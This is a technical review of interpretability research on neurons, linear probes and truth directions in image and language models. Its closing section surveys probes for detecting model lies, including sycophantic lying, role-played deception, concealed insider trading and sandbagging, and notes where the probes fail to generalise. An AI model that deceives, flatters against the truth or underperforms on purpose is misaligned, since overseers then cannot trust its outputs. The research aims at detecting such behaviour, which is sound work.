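Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network had 4,096 units, which it updated after every character. To test what the units had learned, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the units' final values, using labelled reviews and a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. With a cut-off on just one of these units, they could classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096.

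They also held the unit at a fixed value while the network wrote new reviews. At +1 the network wrote praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it wrote mostly complaints, with some favourable sentences. They suggest the favourable sentences may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They printed random samples but didn't score them, so the experiment shows that the unit affects sentiment but not how reliably.

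Radford and colleagues offer two guesses about why sentiment ended up in a single unit. Sentiment is very useful for predicting the rest of a review, and this type of network multiplies each unit by its own gate, which may favour storing a concept along one axis.

They also concluded that almost all the network's information about sentiment was in that unit. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) by removing the unit from the classifier's inputs.

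| Units the classifier could use | Accuracy on short film reviews | Accuracy on long IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |

Removing the sentiment neuron made almost no difference, so the other units must contain nearly all the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units each, and most of them beat the neuron on the short reviews. This comparison slightly favors the classifiers, because each can fit 100 weights to the labels. Although the neuron detects sentiment remarkably well for a single unit, a search for "the" sentiment direction could return many different answers.

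When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, a sentiment neuron appeared again, with its sign reversed. This is some evidence that such neurons aren't a fluke of one training run.

The final values of the units depend heavily on the last few words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every short film review cut the accuracy of a classifier using all 4,096 units from 91.76% to 52.17%, which is close to guessing. Adding one word hardly affected accuracy on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, but adding ten words reduced it to 50.30%. Averaging the units over the whole text made the classifier much more robust. The network therefore seems to track something closer to whether the recent text is favourable than whether the whole review is, and the two rarely differ in ordinary reviews. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the model also performs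 worse as texts become less like reviews.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Finding out how common concept neurons are requires checking every unit against many concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this for image networks, in which a unit is a channel that can be active in some parts of a picture and not in others. The method has four steps.

1. Run pictures through the network in which people have labelled the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, parts, materials and colours.
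2. For each unit, mark the places where its activation is in the top 0.5% of its values over all the pictures.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest ratio, and count it as a detector if the ratio is above 0.04.

The ratio in step 3 is the *intersection over union*, or IoU. With $M$ for the marked pixels and $L$ for the labelled ones,

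$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, trees cover 300, and 16 pixels are in both. The ratio is 16/384, or 0.042, so the unit counts as a tree detector even though 84% of the pixels it marks aren't trees. However, even a good unit can score low, because step 2 fixes the share of pixels each unit marks at 0.5%. If trees cover 5% of all pixels, a unit that marks only trees can reach at most 0.5/5, or 0.1.

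Bau and colleagues used this method to test earlier researchers' claim that random combinations of units look just as meaningful as single units. If that were true, the face neuron would be no more surprising than any other direction. They randomly rotated the 256 axes of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Such a rotation needn't change the network's answers, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeated the test on two versions of AlexNet, and rotation significantly reduced the number in both.

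In these networks, concepts align with single neurons far more often than expected by chance. The networks had learned from human labels of scenes or objects, so the test doesn't show whether training without labels has the same effect. The alignment also depends on details of training. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues think batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

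"Network Dissection" examined versions of AlexNet trained without labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles of photographs or by adding colour to grey ones. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as an input. The scarcity of object detectors is evidence against the idea that any network trained on photographs will develop neurons that detect objects such as trees. But the networks were small by current standards, and their training tasks may not have required much knowledge of objects.

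### Removing trees from generated scenes

Image generators trained without labels gave much better results. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) contains a generator that learns to turn random numbers into pictures indistinguishable from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or living rooms. People had sorted the photographs by scene, but no one had labelled the objects in them.

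Bau and colleagues had a separate network label the objects in the generated pictures, then measured each unit's overlap with those labels as before. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, across different colours, materials and viewpoints. It was one of 31 units in its 512-unit layer that matched tables or parts of tables. A living-room generator had 65 units that matched sofas.

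Overlap shows only that a unit and an object occur together. To find out whether the unit produces the object, they forced sets of units to zero (*ablation*) or to a high value (*insertion*) and generated the same picture again. If $s_c$ is 1 for a pixel that belongs to object $c$ and 0 otherwise, the average causal effect of the units is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{inserted}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{ablated}})],$$

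the difference between how much of the object appears with the units on and with them off.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known result. The researchers switched off the 20 units that best matched trees in a generator of church scenes. Across 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden. This is strong evidence that the units help produce trees and aren't just active when trees appear. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained even with all 20 units off.

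How easily an object could be removed depended on the object and the scene. In the 2018 experiments, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can't produce a scene without the objects that define it.

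Whether an object could be inserted also depended on its surroundings. Turning on 20 door units added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited the building, and most easily where there was already a window. Turning on the same units at the same strength added nothing to the sky or to a tree, because later layers suppressed the change. Calling them "door" units therefore leaves out part of how they work.

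Single units in image networks can be moderately good classifiers. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, one unit distinguished pictures with a large window from pictures without one with 78.2% accuracy, but many windows appeared without activating it. A network trained to classify scenes had a unit that responded to aeroplanes, even though "aeroplane" wasn't one of its categories. On a separate set of photographs, this unit distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

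### Neurons for Spider-Man and Donald Trump

CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, has neurons for much more abstract concepts. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and a picture of the word "spider". Others respond to emotions, regions, religions, holidays and art styles. The captions probably explain much of this, since people write them about these things.

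Goh and colleagues examined their Donald Trump neuron at all levels of activation, whereas most studies cover only the highest. They sorted about 650 pictures by hand. Over 90% of the pictures that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence, and its activation was negative for Martin Luther King Jr. Its activation therefore behaves like a measure of how strongly a picture is associated with Trump. Using the neuron to detect Trump himself requires a high cut-off, which will miss some pictures of him.

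The Trump neuron was the only neuron for a particular person that OpenAI's researchers found in every CLIP model. Most people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own, and the model represents them with combinations of neurons. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* also reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated structure.

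These neurons can also make classification errors easy to cause. A finance neuron in CLIP responds to both piggy banks and the written string "$$$", so writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Money and dollar signs usually appear together in images on the internet, but an adversary can add dollar signs to an image that has nothing to do with money.

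### When the strongest examples mislead

Researchers usually name a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for something they share. These *top-activating examples* are a tiny part of what the neuron responds to. In the living-room generator, people who saw the top 20 pictures for one unit called it "sofa". The automatic method, which used 1,000 pictures, called it "ceiling", because ceilings were the most common match when weaker activations were included.

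The concept a neuron seems to respond to can also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. The top sentences from one dataset suggested a clear pattern, but those from another, a set of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, were unrelated to it. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

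Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the fact that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. For example, if a neuron responds to lists of proper names, the sentences that activate it most might all be about song titles in a collection of music articles and case names in a collection of court reports. Either description would fit its examples but miss the broader pattern. Sentences from the same dataset also lie close together in BERT's activation space, so each dataset tests the neuron in a different region. Some directions did keep a consistent meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

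Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts, even within one dataset. Superposition is one possible cause, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists others. For example, a network could store two concepts as directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both concepts.

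Some of these neurons may also have a single meaning that people have no word for. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a neuron are a concept by definition. In their view, the neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. They cite a 2026 argument by Cammarata that seemingly polysemantic neurons often detect one coherent pattern. A mild case of this problem occurred in the living-room generator, where one unit responded consistently to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture. The automatic method couldn't name the unit because its list of concepts didn't include those bars.

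A neuron might respond to both tigers and cars for a coherent reason that is unfamiliar to people. Such a neuron would be encouraging for anyone trying to understand the network, but it would also be evidence against the claim that networks converge on the concepts people use.

### Whether selective neurons matter to the network

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks rely on the neurons that people find easy to name. They measured how *selective* each unit in an image classifier was for one category:

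$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite category, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other categories. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then switched off one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network performed.

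Selective units were no more important than other units. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to be less important. Networks that had memorised random labels relied more on single units than those that had learned real patterns.

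But removing one unit is a weak test if other units do the same job. The result can also depend heavily on which kind of performance one measures. In the scene classifier with the aeroplane unit, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units (out of 512) that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, which is nearly guessing, while average accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

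Ablation also can't show whether a network needed a selective unit in the first place, because it changes a network that has already adapted to having that unit (*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, 2020). *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) therefore examines networks trained with a penalty on selectivity, and concludes that selective units are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance. Selective units may matter more for learning than for the finished network, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters early in training.

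All of these experiments used classifiers trained with human labels, and most measured selectivity for the labelled categories. They still show that a neuron can track a concept well without the network depending on it, as the sentiment neuron also suggests. This is harmless when the goal is only to read the concept, but it is a serious problem for controlling the network through that neuron, because the network may be able to use other copies of the concept.

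### Descriptions written by language models, and circuits of neurons

Large language models have far too many neurons for people to inspect. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to interpret them. GPT-4 read passages together with a neuron's activation at each word and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone. Each description's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a vague or wrong description scored close to 0.

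GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the neuron has no single meaning, but it can also mean that GPT-4 missed the meaning or that no short phrase expresses it. A high score doesn't prove that the description is right, because the description might still fail on a different kind of text.

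In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube raise or lower the activation of one unit in an image classifier, use an image generator to draw the result, and automatically measure which parts of the picture changed, such as the eyes or the tongue. Their method doesn't rely on the images that activate the unit most.

More recent work looks at small groups of neurons rather than single ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2025), from the research organisation Transluce, traced which neurons cause a language model's answers. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects. When a question required finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small sets of neurons corresponded to individual steps of the reasoning. These results suggest that neurons are more useful than many researchers had assumed,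 though they don't require each neuron to have one meaning.

Another approach is to train models so that their neurons are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The parts of the model that did simple tasks then often contained neurons with plain meanings. In a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, for example, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. The models were less capable as a result, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. So the clarity of a model's neurons depends partly on how it is trained, and the usual ways of training large models don't favour clear neurons very strongly.

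### What share of neurons has one clear meaning

The answer depends mostly on how strict the test is.

| Network | Test for one clear meaning | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet trained on scene labels, last convolutional layer (*Network Dissection*) | Raters agreed with an earlier human description of the unit's top images | 194 of 256 (76%) |
| CLIP, last convolutional layer on the image side (Goh and colleagues) | The researchers judged the neuron interpretable | 76% of a sample of 50 |
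| Generator of living rooms, one middle layer (*GAN Dissection*) | At least half of the annotators used the same word for its top images | 201 of 512 (39%) |
| GPT-2 XL, all neurons (Bills and colleagues) | A description predicted its activations with a score of 0.8 or more | About 1,000 of 307,200 (0.3%) |

In a sample of 50 CLIP neurons, 18% were polysemantic and researchers could not interpret another 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

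The two highest figures come from networks that learned from labels or captions, and the two lowest from networks trained without either. This is consistent with human supervision producing more human-like neurons, but the tests differ too much to establish it. The first three figures are based mainly on what activates a neuron most strongly, while GPT-2's is based on how strongly its neurons respond to each word. The BERT result also suggests that the first three figures would fall if the same people had to find one description that fits several datasets.

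## Linear probes and the search for a truth direction

Most concepts have no neuron of their own, so researchers usually look for a direction that combines many neurons. The standard method is to train a linear probe to distinguish activations for inputs with the concept from activations for inputs without it. The labels train only the probe, so a good probe can still show that a model trained on raw data represents the concept. Truth has become the main test case, because a direction that reliably tracked it could reveal when a model writes something it represents as false.

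### Fitting a probe

Let $h_i$ be the model's activation for example $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the example falls under the concept and −1 if it doesn't. *Logistic regression* chooses the direction $\theta$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(\theta\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Each term in the sum is small when the score $\theta\cdot h_i+b$ is far from zero on the correct side. The last term penalizes large weights. The probe converts a score $z$ into a probability using $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

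*Difference of means* needs no optimisation. Its direction runs from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^- .$$

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even on clean data, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. In an invented example, a true statement adds (1, 0) to the activation and a false one subtracts it. Independently, a statement about a city adds (0.5, 1) and any other statement subtracts it. True statements then have the activations (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and false ones have (−0.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1). Difference of means gives (2, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activation. Logistic regression without a penalty converges towards the direction (2, −1), about 27 degrees away. This direction is the better classifier because the effect of cities cancels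 out, so all true statements get the same score and so do all false ones. But it is a worse choice for steering, because adding it to an activation would also change how city-like the statement is.

Marks and Tegmark use the difference of means as the concept's direction. When they classify new examples of the same kind as the training data, they multiply this direction by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which tilts the decision boundary much as logistic regression does.

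### Whether the model or the probe deserves the credit

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself from almost any activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much this matters for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model trained on raw text. Its *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. The model can't have learned these assignments, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

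A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Results like these are a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the linear probe also memorised many of the random labels.

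Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That seems too strong, because a control task can't detect a flaw in the dataset. If the true statements in a dataset are also the plausible ones, a probe for plausibility will be as accurate and as selective as a probe for truth. Distinguishing the two requires data in which some true statements are implausible or some false ones are plausible.

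Another control is to probe a network with random weights. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using true and false statements about animals. Four kinds of probe scored AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1.0 on the trained one, so the probes weren't creating the distinction by themselves.

### Information that a model carries and information that it uses

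Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property, such as part of speech, by removing it from the activations and checking how the model's predictions change. One way to remove a property is to train a linear probe, delete the direction it found, and repeat with what remains. The study found that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the property for its main task.

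In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with substitutes made of many simple units, few of which are active at once. This let them trace which units raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the probability of the next token.

Switching off the units that mattered only to the probe cut the probe's score from 103 to 41 but never changed the predicted token. Switching off the units that mattered only to the predicted token changed that token every time and left the probe's score at 102. This makes sense because a model can represent a quoted insult as toxic while predicting that the platform "removed" it.

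Truthfulness was less separable. Without the units that mattered only to the probe, the truth score fell from 42 to 30 and a quarter of the tokens changed. Without the units that mattered to both the probe and the output, the score fell to 3 and two-thirds of the tokens changed. So this truth probe depends partly on computations that affect the output, though a changed token doesn't show that the model was using them to judge truth.

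### Looking for truth without labels

Needing labels is a serious limitation if the aim is to learn what a model represents about questions that people can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS), which uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

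1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and once with "No" ($x^-$).
2. Record the model's activation for each version.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Find a linear probe $p$, with outputs between 0 and 1, that minimises the average over all questions of

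$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two labellings was more accurate.

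CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, placing wrong answers before the question reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but didn't hurt CCS (82.1% before, 83.8% after). This suggested that the probe was tracking something other than what the model was about to write.

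But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 and 0 for the two versions of every question with an even number of words, and 0 and 1 for every other question. It would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can express this property or that training would find it, so the property CCS finds depends on which ones are easiest to extract from the activations.

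Farquhar and colleagues showed that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find the wrong features. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance level, while many of the probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

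In a subtler version, Alice dislikes capitalism, so in the example answers she always gets the topic wrong when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave the wrong answer Alice would give for new texts about companies.

Simpler methods that ignore consistency, such as taking the direction in which the paired activations vary most, gave similar predictions to CCS in most of the experiments. CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from the contrasting pairs and little from the logic of negation. CCS scored well originally because, with ordinary prompts, the most prominent contrast is often which answer is right. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most salient difference is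 not necessarily knowledge.

Whether a better consistency test could fix this depends partly on how many features in a model behave like truth. Burns suggested that there are only a few, so people could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting text from the internet requires representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs is also roughly consistent. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whose beliefs a direction represents, which is the identifiability problem again.

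### A truth direction found with labels

Marks and Tegmark used labels, but they chose data in which the true statements were not always the plausible ones. Their statements were simple and uncontroversial, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" or comparisons of two numbers. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability the model gave it was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for the negated versions. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely last words in text that contained no facts. Those probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the models represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

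The truth probes transferred well in the two larger models tested. Probes trained on statements comparing the size of two numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

To test whether LLaMA-2-13B uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words and checked whether the model then labelled them "TRUE". In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled the false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones.

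| What the probe was trained on | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities, with negated statements | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Which number is larger | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Likely and unlikely text without facts | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two methods were about equally accurate as classifiers here, so accuracy is a poor guide to which direction will change the model's output. In the last row, a direction for likely text worked almost as well as most of the truth directions, which weakens the case for a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always the likely ones (a correlation of 0.95). A successful intervention on that dataset therefore doesn't by itself show that the direction represents truth. Their statements also can't be used to separate what is true from what is commonly believed.

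### What happens when the statement contains "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier supervised probe by Azaria and Mitchell, and found that both fail to generalise in very basic ways. For example, the supervised probe lost roughly 20% of its accuracy on statements with negations, according to Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs.

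Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a repair that uses two directions instead of one. The idea is easiest to see in a formula. Let $\tau$ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let $p$ be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Apart from an average that doesn't depend on truth, the activation is roughly

$$\tau\, t_G+\tau p\, t_P .$$

The general direction $t_G$ points towards truth in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity direction $t_P$ points towards truth in affirmative statements and towards falsehood in negated ones. It might represent something like close association between terms, since "Paris" and "France" go together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

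A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements finds $t_G+t_P$. In negated statements, truth moves the activation along $t_G-t_P$, so the probe separates them by an amount proportional to

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2 .$$

A probe trained only on affirmative statements classifies negated ones correctly if the general truth direction $t_G$ is longer than the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$. It performs at chance if the two have the same length and reverses the labels if $t_P$ is longer. Training on both affirmative and negated statements lets a probe isolate $t_G$. Bürger and colleagues built a detector this way that sorted simple statements with 94% accuracy, and they report in their slides 93.8% accuracy on lies in 52 realistic scenarios.

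Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the relative strength of the polarity direction and the general direction changes across the layers of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. In layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues took their measurements, each direction explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe transferred to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

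The model matters as well as the layer. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe counted as working if its AUROC was above 0.5, which only requires beating chance, but the trend supports their view that some of the earlier failures came from the models rather than the probes.

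### From simple facts to other tasks

Poulis and colleagues also tested harder statements. A probe trained on claims about which of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on claims that required counting over five cities. A probe trained on the counting claims scored 0.82, so the activations contained the information, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on one-step sums did well on other one-step sums but much worse on sums with two or three steps. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the directions considerably.

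Azizian and colleagues probed for a related property, whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. This isn't quite the same as truth, because a probe could succeed by detecting how confident the model is. They trained a probe on each of seven question sets, which included trivia, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred well between similar kinds of trivia but poorly between most other pairs of sets. Training on six sets didn't solve the problem of poor transfer to the seventh.

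They describe the directions as nearly orthogonal because most of the cosine similarities were below 0.5. That is an overstatement, since two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. The failures to transfer don't depend on this description, though.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got much better transfer with simpler material. They wrote true and false statements of four kinds (definitions, facts about the world, logic and fiction) and added judgments about whether an action is wrong. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others. For example, one trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world.

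The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. To collect *sycophantic* lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. The model may instead have been persuaded, in which case there was no lie to detect. Restricting the data to questions that the model had first answered correctly, or confidently, gave similar results, but this doesn't fully rule out persuasion.

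In the *expectation-inverted* data, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then violated the user's expectations, so Ying and colleagues labelled them as lies. Under these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score close to 0 and one that tracked honesty towards the user would score close to 1, but the score was 0.55. People might well disagree about whether a true statement made in that role is a lie, so part of the problem is with the concept rather than the model.

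When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one of them.

### When two directions count as similar

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with one that takes the data into account. For probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations, their *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* is

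$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}} .$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. For example, the probes might be (1, 3) and (1, −3), with uncorrelated coordinates whose variances are 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is 0.998, because the second coordinate varies too little to affect the scores much. Real activations also vary much more along some dimensions than others. In the data of Ying and colleagues, they varied mainly along fewer than 100 dimensions out of 8,192.

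The weighted similarity predicted AUROC on a new domain with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because if a probe trained on the new domain is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores correlate with it should also do well. Computing the similarity requires training that second probe on labels from the new domain, so it can't be used to predict how a probe will do on a kind of lie no one has thought of. But the result shows that small ordinary cosines are weak evidence that a model represents two kinds of truth separately.

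### Human feedback and deliberate deception

Ying and colleagues found that *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into a chat model, moves sycophantic lies further from other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on simple statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both Llama-70B and Llama-8B before post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The change appeared in Qwen models too, though only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they haven't shown that one causes the other. The models without post-training are better evidence of what unsupervised learning produces, and their truth directions seem somewhat more general.

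Probes for deliberate deception show the same mixture of success and failure. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on a model playing deceptive roles and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealing insider trading, and 0.606 on one about *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). They then limited the probe to between 8 and 15 directions, chosen using labels from the dataset being tested. The two lower scores rose by more than 0.2, even though the probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. So the datasets shared a signal that ordinary training had missed. When they instead chose directions using a language model's descriptions of them, without the new labels, they recovered 78% of the possible gain on the harder insider-trading dataset but only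 25% on sandbagging.

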